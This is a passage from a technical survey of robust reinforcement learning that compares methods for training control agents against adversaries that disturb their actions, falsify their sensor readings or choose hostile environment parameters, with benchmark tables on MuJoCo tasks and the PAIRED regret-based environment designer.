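The policy iteration above requires knowing the transition probabilities and rewards. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement for the probabilistic version. It assumes finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1.

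The ARRLC algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of Q for every state, action and time step. The agent picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the adversary picks the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. During training, the program executes the adversary's choice with probability α. After each episode, it updates its counts of what followed each action, then recomputes both estimates backwards from the last step. Rarely tried actions have a wide gap between the two estimates, so both players tend to choose them.

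For small ε, ARRLC finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case return, with high probability, after a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than this rate even without an adversary, so protection against replaced actions adds at most logarithmic factors. General algorithms for zero-sum Markov games need more episodes, by a factor of A or H². A simpler variant of ARRLC that does not store transition counts also pays the factor of H², which is 10,000 for episodes of 100 steps.

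ARRLC also provides a certificate, which is a lower bound on the policy's true worst-case return. With high probability, that return is above the pessimistic estimate for the starting state. Testing the policy against a fresh attacker gives only an upper estimate. The certificate applies only to problems small enough to fit in a table.

Liu and colleagues trained with α = 0.2 on two tasks. In one, Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 100 for a fall. The shortest route takes ten steps along the edge. If each step carries a 20 per cent chance of a push downwards, an agent on that route has only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of crossing without a fall, so a longer route away from the edge is worth the extra moves.

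The second task was the inverted pendulum. On both tasks, ARRLC generally earned much more reward under disturbed actions than a similar algorithm without the adversary, and it learned faster than an earlier robust method. But the tests used random actions or one fixed disturbance, such as a constant leftward force on the cart, rather than a trained attacker.

### Finding the worst action without training an adversary

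Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, removed the adversary's network from training on continuous control tasks. The environment executes a + δ, where no component of the disturbance δ may exceed ε in size. In place of a second policy, they train a critic that assumes the worst disturbance at every future step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

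Repeating this update converges to the return of π against its optimal adversary. The designer then improves π against the same minimum and repeats both steps. If the calculations are exact, no round lowers the worst-case return. The method optimizes the max-min value directly, so it does not need a saddle point to exist.

With networks, the program approximates the minimum by taking 15 to 20 small gradient descent steps on the critic with respect to δ. Nie and colleagues also keep an ordinary critic and train the policy on a weighted mixture of the two, with 40 to 60 per cent of the weight on the ordinary one. The trained policy is therefore a compromise between nominal and worst-case performance. In the version built on TD3, a successor to DDPG, the gradients from the two critics often conflict, and the program then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other.

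The table gives mean returns for this version, OA-TD3, on four MuJoCo tasks, with at least ten seeds per method. "Attacked" means under the strongest of the paper's four attacks, which trains a new worst-case critic against each frozen policy.

| Task | Condition | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | 2019 methods | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No attack | 5548 | 5330 | 705 | 6228 |
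| Ant | Attacked | 719 | 2130 | 56 | 2853 |
| Walker2d | No attack | 3953 | 3830 | 2616 | 4725 |
| Walker2d | Attacked | 740 | 1064 | 1070 | 1172 |
| Hopper | No attack | 3155 | 2887 | 2865 | 3618 |
| Hopper | Attacked | 621 | 778 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | No attack | 9745 | 11167 | 1461 | 12088 |
| HalfCheetah | Attacked | 2941 | 2902 | 676 | 3228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest mean in every row, but under attack its lead over the next-best method exceeds the reported error only on Ant. Its advantage is clearer against a weaker attack that uses an ordinary critic. On Ant, random noise alone accounts for much of the gain under attack.

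The column for the 2019 methods shows the better of the two versions in each case. These methods came closest to TD3 on Hopper, where Tessler and colleagues had tuned them, and did very badly on Ant and HalfCheetah. Nie and colleagues used the settings recommended in 2019. If they also kept DDPG as the base algorithm, part of the gap reflects the difference between DDPG and TD3. Still, the earlier finding that action adversaries improve nominal performance did not hold in this comparison.

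A separate experiment with PPO shows why the critic has to account for future interference. Nie and colleagues replaced the worst-case critic with an ordinary one, which assumes that interference stops after the current step. On Hopper, this lowered the return under the strongest attack from 2,575 to 1,852. Plain PPO earned 1,473.

The protection also fades quickly as disturbances grow. Walker2d agents trained with ε = 0.2 earned 4,099 under the strongest attack at 0.1, 1,172 at 0.2 and 351 at 0.4. These figures may overstate the protection, because they come from a single kind of learned attacker. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, which studied attacks on observations, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the best attacker settings against one agent were often ineffective against another, so they used 2,328 learned attackers per agent.

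On Walker2d, OA-TD3 took 5.4 hours, against 1.9 for TD3 with the same number of steps, mostly because it searches for δ repeatedly. It matched TD3's nominal return in about half the steps, but that still took 2.7 hours. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only continuous actions and assumes that the bound ε stays the same throughout an episode.

### Policies trained on recorded data

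All of these methods let the agent practise under interference, but many newer robot policies learn mainly from recorded demonstrations and cannot practise recovering from a disturbed action. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Disturbing the actions did more damage than disturbing the images, instructions or surroundings. Action noise of 0.05 cut the success rate of one leading model, π0, to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. They contrast this with action-robust reinforcement learning, where noise of 0.1 or more is common. Their explanation is that one wrong movement takes the robot into situations absent from the recordings, where further errors build up.

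Their remedy uses recorded actions and needs no simulator. For each action, the program finds the small change that most increases the model's training error, then trains the model on both the original and the changed action. Combined with similar training for images and instructions, this raised π0's average success rate by 12.6 percentage points across 17 kinds of disturbance.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) first trains the agent on recordings, then has it practise in an environment that disturbs its actions with a set probability. An evolutionary search finds the harmful disturbances beforehand, which avoids training an adversary during practice. But the search targets the policy learned from recordings, so its disturbances may no longer be the most harmful once the agent has adapted.

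## Adversaries that change what the agent observes

An adversary can also make a robot move wrongly without interfering with its motors, by giving the agent false readings of its surroundings. For example, if a GPS unit places a car slightly to one side of its true position, a program that relies on the reading may steer the car into a wall, even though the car responds correctly to every command. Later sections cover two other examples, faulty sensors on a wind farm and hostile text shown to a language model.

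### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent a perturbed state ŝ. The agent acts on ŝ, but the world moves on from s:

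$$\lVert \hat s_t-s_t\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first condition limits the error in any single reading to ε, the adversary's budget. In the MuJoCo experiments below, ε is between 0.05 and 0.15 on normalised readings.

When the adversary changes the agent's reading from s to ŝ, the agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ) instead of π(· | s). *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attack on observations is therefore also an attack on the policy. The adversary can cause only actions that the agent would take somewhere within ε of the true state, so its power depends on the agent, unlike that of an adversary with a fixed share of the motor command. If the agent reacts the same way to all readings within ε, the adversary cannot change its actions.

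As with forces, finding the best attack on a frozen agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's "action" is the reading it shows, its reward is −r, and the frozen agent becomes part of the environment. The agent's worst-case value satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s:\,\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

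and repeating this update converges to it.

Even when the adversary is frozen, the true state stays hidden from the agent. The agent therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action may depend on everything it has seen and done so far. Its problem was simpler in the 2017 loop, where it saw the true state and could treat a frozen adversary's pushes as part of the physics.

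### A two-state example

Suppose a world has two states and never leaves the one it starts in. Action A pays 1 per step in state 1, action B pays 1 per step in state 2, and every other combination pays nothing. The adversary may show either state as the other. Let p be the probability that the agent plays A when it sees "1", and q the probability that it plays A when it sees "2". In state 1 the adversary shows whichever reading makes A less likely, and in state 2 whichever makes B less likely. The agent's expected pay per step is therefore

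$$v_1=\min(p,q),\qquad v_2=1-\max(p,q),\qquad v_1+v_2=1-|p-q|\le 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a payment of 1 per step is worth 100 in total.

| Policy | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading (p = 1, q = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 100 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 |

The obvious policy, which is perfect without an adversary, earns nothing in either state. No policy is best in both states, because earning 100 in state 1 requires always playing A, which earns 0 in state 2. Zhang and colleagues proved the general result with a similar three-state example. An ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, always has a policy that is best from every state. A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still rank policies by their average value. If state 1 is more likely, "always A" ranks first, and if both are equally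 likely, the last three policies tie.

The coin toss guarantees 50 from either state, but every deterministic policy earns 0 from at least one. Randomisation helps because the adversary cannot exploit a reading that the agent ignores.

Memory can help even more. Suppose instead that the state switches at every step and each episode starts in state 1. A policy that uses only the current reading still earns at most 1 over any two steps, but an agent that counts steps can play A, B, A, B and earn 1 at every step, whatever the adversary shows. More generally, an agent with memory can compare a new reading with the state its past actions should have led to.

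### Smoothness as a first defence

Early attempts put attacked observations straight into the training data, with poor results. Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper agents under attack for half of their steps, and these agents earned 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for plain PPO. Their own remedy limits how much the agent's behaviour changes between nearby readings. It rests on the bound

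$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,r_{\max}\;\max_{s,\hat s}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

where D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two action distributions differ, and r_max is the largest reward in size. The left side is the most that an attack can cost the agent. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, although the return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005.

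As a training penalty, the idea works much better than the bound suggests. For each state, the program searches for the nearby observation that changes the agent's action most, then penalises that change. With this penalty, the lowest average return on Humanoid under five kinds of attack rose from 884 to 6,074, and the return without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624.

A smooth policy can still be fragile. Suppose an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. Even a tiny steering error on the narrow bridge ends in a fall, so penalizing changes in steering does not remove the danger. The agent should take the wide bridge in fog, and to learn this it has to experience, or at least estimate, the long-run effect of false readings.

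### Alternating training with a learned attacker

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. Its network outputs a change to the agent's observation, which the program clips to the maximum size allowed. Earlier attacks on plain PPO agents had made the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah almost stop. The learned attacker made them run backwards, and their returns became negative.

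The training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses the same loop as the 2017 method, but the adversary changes the agent's readings instead of applying forces. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. Memory had already helped in a small grid world without neural networks, where an adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell kept driving a policy that was optimal without the adversary into traps. A controller with only eight memory states, which a planning program computed against this adversary, almost eliminated the damage.

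Their experiments on robots test each component of the method separately. The "Attacked" column gives the lowest return under six kinds of attack, with hundreds of attackers per agent. Each row describes the agent with median robustness out of 21.

| Training | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5687 | −872 | 4472 | 1086 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4292 | 2511 | 4487 | 2908 |
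| Memory | 5696 | −513 | 2785 | 1259 |
| Learned attacker | 4894 | 33 | 3138 | 2213 |
| Learned attacker, memory | 5612 | 716 | 3920 | 3219 |
| Learned attacker, memory, smoothness penalty | 5359 | 3765 | 3842 | 3239 |

Memory helped agents that trained against an attacker but did little for an agent that trained without one. On Ant, the smoothness penalty mattered more than memory or training against an attacker. The Ant agent observes 111 readings, compared with 17 for Walker2d, so the attacker has to search a much larger space and may have been too weak for the agent to learn much from it.

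### A two-part attacker

Sun and colleagues made that search smaller. Most changes to 111 readings have little effect on the agent's eight motor commands, so their attacker first chooses what to make the agent do. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a harmful target action. An actor, which isn't learned, then searches within the budget for the reading that brings the agent's action closest to that target. On Ant, the director chooses eight numbers instead of 111. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an exact actor, is the best possible attacker. Unlike ATLA's attacker, the actor needs access to the agent's network, but a designer training the agent already has it.

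In Pong, this attacker lowered the agent's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible, −21, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 of its range. That is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image, too small for the image to store.

The table gives returns on Ant with ε = 0.15. The 2020 Robust Sarsa attack trains a critic for the frozen agent, then gives the agent the observation that leads it to the action this critic rates worst.

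| Agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | ATLA's attacker | Two-part attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5687 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 5359 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |
| Trained against the two-part attacker | 5469 | 4124 | 3694 | 2986 |

ATLA's best Ant agent thus lost almost all of its apparent robustness within a year, at the same budget. Its earlier score of 3,765 was the lowest that hundreds of attackers had produced, but it was still far above the true worst case. But the two-part attacker is not always stronger in practice. On HalfCheetah, it reduced plain PPO's score to −356, while ATLA's attacker reduced it to −660.

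### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Both methods spend about half of their simulated steps on the attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, replaced the attacker with a second critic. Their method, WocaR, learns the return that the agent would earn if every later reading were as harmful as possible:

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_\epsilon(s')}Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a')\Big]$$

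A_ε(s′) is the set of all actions the agent would take in response to some reading within ε of s′. Nie and colleagues' later method for disturbed actions has the same form, but the designer fixes the range of disturbances in that method, while here the range follows from the agent's policy.

Finding this set exactly is hard, so the program computes an upper and a lower limit for each motor command by passing the range of possible readings through the network layer by layer. The resulting box includes some combinations of commands that no single reading could produce, so the worst-case estimate tends to be too pessimistic. The program then uses gradient descent to search for the worst action in the box. The agent trains to raise both its ordinary value and this worst-case value, with an extra smoothness penalty in the states where a wrong action does the most harm.

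On Walker, Liang and colleagues report that the WocaR agent earned 20 per cent more return under the strongest attack than an agent trained against the two-part attacker, with about half the samples and half the running time. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the other agent hopped on one leg, which may mean it had adapted to one particular attacker. But WocaR's robustness depends on a learned critic, and if that critic misjudges a state, there is no attacker during training to expose the mistake.

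### Perturbations linked over time

All these adversaries may reverse their perturbation completely from one step to the next. Real errors usually persist, as when a wind keeps blowing from the same side. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, added a second limit. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, then

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon$$

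They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so the error in a reading takes at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

Liang and colleagues found that adding the second limit could make learned attacks stronger, because the attacker had fewer options to search. The best attack within both limits cannot harm the agent more than the best attack within the first alone, so in those cases the attackers held only to the first limit had missed better attacks available to them. WocaR agents, which kept their balance under standard attacks, tended to fall to one side when the perturbations persisted.

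Their defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries. In each round, the program

1. measures the return of every agent against every adversary and solves the resulting table of payoffs as a one-step game, which yields a mixture of agents and a mixture of adversaries;
2. trains a new agent against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of agents;
3. adds both to the collection.

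GRAD outputs a mixture of agents. An agent trained only against the latest adversary may lose the ability to handle earlier ones, so GRAD keeps training against any that still matter. On five MuJoCo tasks, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods to both persistent and ordinary perturbations. It takes a lot of computation because every round trains two new policies, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case. The convergence proof covers only tasks of fixed length with finitely many actions, but the robots in the experiments have continuous actions.

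### Training both sides from shared data

The methods so far mostly discard their experience after each update, because ATLA's attacker has to learn how the current agent reacts to false readings, and old episodes record how an older agent reacted. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) removes this obstacle with a method called VALT, for virtual alternative training. It starts from an identity. For a given agent, the adversary's value of showing ŝ in state s is the negative of the agent's own value, averaged over the actions it would take on seeing ŝ:

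$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

One critic can therefore serve both the agent and the adversary. It learns from stored records of a true state, an action, a reward and the next true state. Each record describes only the physics, so it remains valid whichever reading prompted the action. The program uses the agent's current network to compute how the agent would react to a false reading, without running new episodes.

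The adversary is deliberately imperfect, as in QARL. It pays a price for departing from random readings within the budget, so it shows each permitted reading with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\tau}$$

V(s, ŝ) is the agent's value if it acts on ŝ in state s, including SAC's bonus for randomness, and τ is a temperature. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS needs no adversary network and instead mixes random readings with the worst one, which it finds by gradient descent on the critic. In both versions, repeated updates provably converge to the value of a fixed agent against its softened adversary if the calculations are exact.

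The stored data still differs from the situations that the current agent and adversary would create. The program collects some of its experience with clean readings and some with perturbed ones, and an even split generally worked well. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when all the readings were perturbed, because the agent became too pessimistic.

### Sample savings and scores

The 2025 experiments retrained the main earlier methods and, for each method and task, tested only the agent from the median training run. The table shows each agent's lowest average return under any attack, including learned attackers of both earlier kinds. Steps are in millions and follow the same order as the tasks.

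| Training | Simulated steps | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5 / 5 / 5 / 10 | 2839 | 1528 | 281 | 3196 |
| ATLA | 10 / 10 / 10 / 20 | 3504 | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 |
| Two-part attacker | 10 / 10 / 10 / 20 | 3235 | 1020 | 1625 | 2700 |
| WocaR | 2 / 2 / 2 / 10 | 1566 | 1575 | 3791 | −637 |
| SAC | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | −51 | 2979 | 337 | −1953 |
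| SAC, smoothness penalty | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 2026 | 2947 | 5180 | 68 |
| SAC, separate PPO attacker | 6 / 5.5 / 6.5 / 13 | 1823 | 3198 | 1343 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 4647 | 3212 | 3442 | 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 3584 | 2986 | 4981 | 2757 |

VALT used between a twentieth and a seventh as many simulated steps as ATLA. Much of this saving comes from SAC, which needs just as few steps when trained without an adversary. VALT itself contributes an adversary that adds no steps, whereas a separately trained attacker multiplied the steps by four or more. Fewer steps may not mean less computing time, because VALT-EPS has to search repeatedly for the worst reading.

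The gain in robustness is less uniform. HalfCheetah is the only task on which VALT clearly beats every earlier method. Plain SAC does nearly as well on Hopper, SAC with the smoothness penalty scores highest on Walker2d, and PPO with that penalty scores highest on Ant. VALT also includes the penalty on every task except Walker2d. Its adversary adds robustness beyond the penalty's on HalfCheetah and Ant, where SAC with the penalty alone scored far lower. Scores vary widely between episodes. VALT-EPS's score of 3,442 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,428.

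Without an attack, VALT-EPS scored 6,027 on HalfCheetah, far below SAC's 10,985. Most of that loss probably comes from the smoothness penalty, since SAC with the penalty alone scored 6,350. On Ant, VALT lost little or nothing. VALT's agents act only on the current reading, without the memory that helped ATLA's agents.

The attacks differed between agents. SAC trains a critic that scores individual actions, and one attack uses that critic to find the most harmful reading. This attack produced VALT-EPS's lowest scores on Ant and HalfCheetah. PPO's critic scores only states, so PPO agents faced a weaker version of the attack, and their scores may look better by comparison than they should.

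The attacker's learning algorithm can matter even more. On Walker2d, an agent trained with PPO and the smoothness penalty still scored about 4,000 against both kinds of learned attacker when the attackers trained with PPO, but less than 300 at the same budget when they trained with SAC. Results also differ between training runs of the same method. On Ant, the retrained ATLA agent scored 2,408 under a two-part attacker trained with PPO, while the agent that Sun and colleagues attacked had scored only 220.

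## Adversaries that choose the environment

An adversary can set up the environment before the episode begins, for example by choosing the robot's mass or the walls of a maze, and then leave it unchanged, instead of applying forces, disturbing actions or falsifying readings while the agent acts. This models many real errors better, since a robot that is heavier than expected stays heavier throughout the episode.

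### Choosing mass and friction from a range

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, ask the designer for a list of uncertain parameters and a range for each. They give the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. Each arm's parameters stay fixed, but one controller has to work on all of them. If ω is a setting of the parameters and Ω the set of allowed settings, the objective is

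$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\omega\in\Omega}\;J(\pi,\omega)$$

The M2TD3 method extends TD3. The critic receives ω as an extra input and learns Q(s, a, ω), the return from action a in state s when the parameters are ω. The policy does not receive ω, because a real robot would not have access to it. The adversary is just a current guess ω̂ at the worst setting, so it needs no network of its own.

1. Before each episode, the program draws ω from the whole range early in training, and later from close to ω̂. It runs the episode and stores every step together with ω.
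2. It updates the critic from the stored steps.
3. At regular intervals, it changes the policy's weights to raise Q at ω̂, and at the same moment moves ω̂ to lower Q.

A single guess can get stuck. If a pole is hard to balance when very light and harder when very heavy, ω̂ may settle on the light pole and never reach the heavy one. M2TD3 therefore keeps five guesses and trains the agent against whichever looks worst. It replaces any guess that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On an inverted pendulum with an unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of about 100.

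### One choice per episode or one per step

Iyengar's recursion for robust Markov decision processes lets the adversary choose again at every step. So does M3DDPG, an earlier method that Tanabe and colleagues adapted for comparison. The two assumptions give the critic different targets:

$$\text{per episode: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega)\qquad\quad \text{per step: } r+\gamma\min_{\omega'}Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega')$$

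Suppose a robot climbs a ramp and then slides a box across the floor. It loses 10 units of reward if friction is low on the ramp, and 10 if friction is high while it slides the box. If the adversary must fix the friction for the whole episode, the robot loses 10 at either setting. If the adversary can switch from low to high friction after the ramp, the robot loses 20.

Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method on 19 MuJoCo tasks with one to three unknown parameters. They tested each policy on a grid with ten values per parameter and recorded the lowest average return. The last three columns below use DDPG instead of TD3, so they are comparable with each other.

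| Task (unknown parameters) | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation, TD3 | Per episode, DDPG | Per step, DDPG | 2017 method, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (1) | 3840 | 3510 | 1280 | 490 | −1240 |
| HalfCheetah (2) | 2610 | 2120 | 2540 | −580 | −700 |
| Inverted pendulum (1) | 822 | 318 | 649 | 109 | 153 |
| Walker (3) | 1940 | 1320 | 820 | 280 | 0 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomisation had a higher average score on 13, though not the same 13. Each method thus tended to score higher on the quantity it optimises. However, domain randomisation had the higher worst-case score on both tasks with narrow ranges, perhaps because an average is easier to optimise reliably than a minimum.

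The 2017 column is weak evidence about the original algorithm because Tanabe and colleagues replaced its forces with a network that picks parameters, and the resulting agents often failed to learn. On Ant, even their average return was −820. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to alternating training, and they give an example where it diverges even though a saddle point exists. One player picks x to maximise y² − x² + αxy, and the other picks y to minimise it. The best replies are x = αy/2 and y = −αx/2. With α = 4, a start at x = 1 leads to y = −2, then x = −4, then y = 8, and the values keep growing in size. Simultaneous gradient steps on the same function converge to (0, 0) if they are small enough.

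### Standard tests

Zouitine and colleagues built their benchmark suite, RRLS, around similar parameter ranges, many of them extreme. HalfCheetah's friction, normally 0.4, ranges from 0.1 to 4.0, and its torso mass, normally 6.36, ranges from 0.1 to 7.0. They trained five methods based on TD3 for five million steps with ten seeds each, and tested them on a grid of values for three parameters. The "2019 method" in the table is Tessler and colleagues' method, in which the adversary blends its action with the agent's.

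| Task | Score | TD3 alone | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | 2017 method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Worst | −124 | 20 | 2323 | 960 | −745 |
| Ant | Average | 2600 | 7501 | 5577 | 4651 | 4198 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst | −546 | 2211 | 2032 | −212 | −819 |
| HalfCheetah | Average | 2351 | 6170 | 4001 | 207 | 1389 |
| Hopper | Worst | 69 | 245 | 274 | 170 | 6 |
| Hopper | Average | 733 | 1688 | 1193 | 276 | 340 |
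| Walker | Worst | 114 | 1318 | 2214 | 360 | 16 |
| Walker | Average | 2965 | 4611 | 4311 | 2493 | 1501 |
| Humanoid standing up | Worst | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 67,822 | 48,319 |
| Humanoid standing up | Average | 100,533 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 104,765 | 92,972 |

The 2017 method improved the worst case on every task, but it lowered the average on three of the five. Domain randomisation beat it in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and on average on all five tasks. The paper's text states the opposite about the worst case, but its scores are clear. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 had an advantage because they trained on the same ranges that the test used. The humanoid scores vary too much to rank the methods. M2TD3's worst-case score on that task has a standard deviation of 24,317.

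Zouitine and colleagues also tested agents against the adversaries used to train them. The 2019 method's HalfCheetah agent earned a return of 10,990 against its own adversary but −819 in the worst environment on the grid. An agent can therefore earn a high return in adversarial training without being robust to changes in its body.

RRLS changes only the physics, while *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers more of the ways a deployed agent can go wrong. It can disturb observations, actions and reward signals as well as the dynamics, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), which describes both suites as new and not yet widely adopted.

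In the most recent comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. They scored performance on a scale with two fixed reference returns set at 0 and 100. Robust methods outscored ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels and by 5.1 at the most severe. Methods that disturb the training environment, which include the 2017 method and domain randomisation, scored 6.6 points higher than the ordinary algorithms they build on (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 9.6).

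A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. Domain randomisation with SAC did best against changed dynamics, as expected, but also against delayed commands. ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty, which trains against false readings, also did best against disturbed actions, though it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for other PPO methods. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, that ATLA agent and the strongest agent trained on recorded data both fell below half their nominal scores.

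### Why a minimiser builds impossible tasks

A few numbers cannot describe every feature of an environment. Another car's position, for example, is part of the state. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) change the simulator's state directly, without training an adversary. They follow the slope of the agent's critic V towards a state that it values less:

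$$s'=s-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla V(s)}{\lVert\nabla V(s)\rVert}$$

The simulation then continues from s′. The reported gains in robustness are greater than those from trained adversaries, with less computation. The limit ε keeps each change small, so the new situation is usually close to one that the agent has already met.

An adversary that designs the whole layout of a maze can wall off the goal. It will do so if its reward is the negative of the agent's return, and the agent then has nothing to learn from. The max-min objective causes this problem, so better training would not help. If the set of mazes includes even one that nobody can solve, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and an expert scores no higher under the objective than an agent that stands still.

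*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) instead rewards the adversary for the agent's regret, which is the best possible return in the environment minus the agent's own.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Minimiser's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
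| Easy | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |

A minimiser chooses the unsolvable maze. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the hard one, where the agent has the most to gain.

When the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated, minimising the largest regret also selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. Suppose success in a maze gives a reward between 8 and 10, and failure gives one between 0 and 2. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze never has a regret above 2, while a policy that fails in any solvable maze has a regret of at least 6 there. Dennis and colleagues prove that this result holds whenever the gap between success and failure rewards is wider than the spread within each.

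### PAIRED and its three learners

Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a third learner. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains an antagonist alongside the agent and the adversary that builds the environment. The antagonist attempts the same environment as the agent but is on the adversary's side. Each round has three steps.

1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
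2. The agent and the antagonist each run several episodes in the finished maze.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return. It rewards the adversary and the antagonist with this number and the agent with its negative.

The agent cannot affect the antagonist's score, so it still trains to raise its own return. The adversary gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve better than the agent. If quick solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze in which the agent fails, because the antagonist finishes sooner there. As the agent learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

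Dennis and colleagues tested navigation agents in human-designed mazes, using five seeds and ten trials per seed. The agents saw only a small area around them. PAIRED agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against a minimiser and none for agents trained with domain randomisation. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others never did. Agents trained with any of the three methods did well in simple rooms.

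PAIRED was also tested on a Hopper whose adversary added torques at the joints. The adversary's strength rose from 10 to 100 per cent of the agent's over 300 iterations. At full strength, an adversary trained to minimise the agent's return drove it to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable. After training, PAIRED agents were more robust to changes in mass and friction. The comparison was weak, though, because designers normally cap a minimising adversary's force at a level that the agent can withstand.

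### When regret is only an estimate

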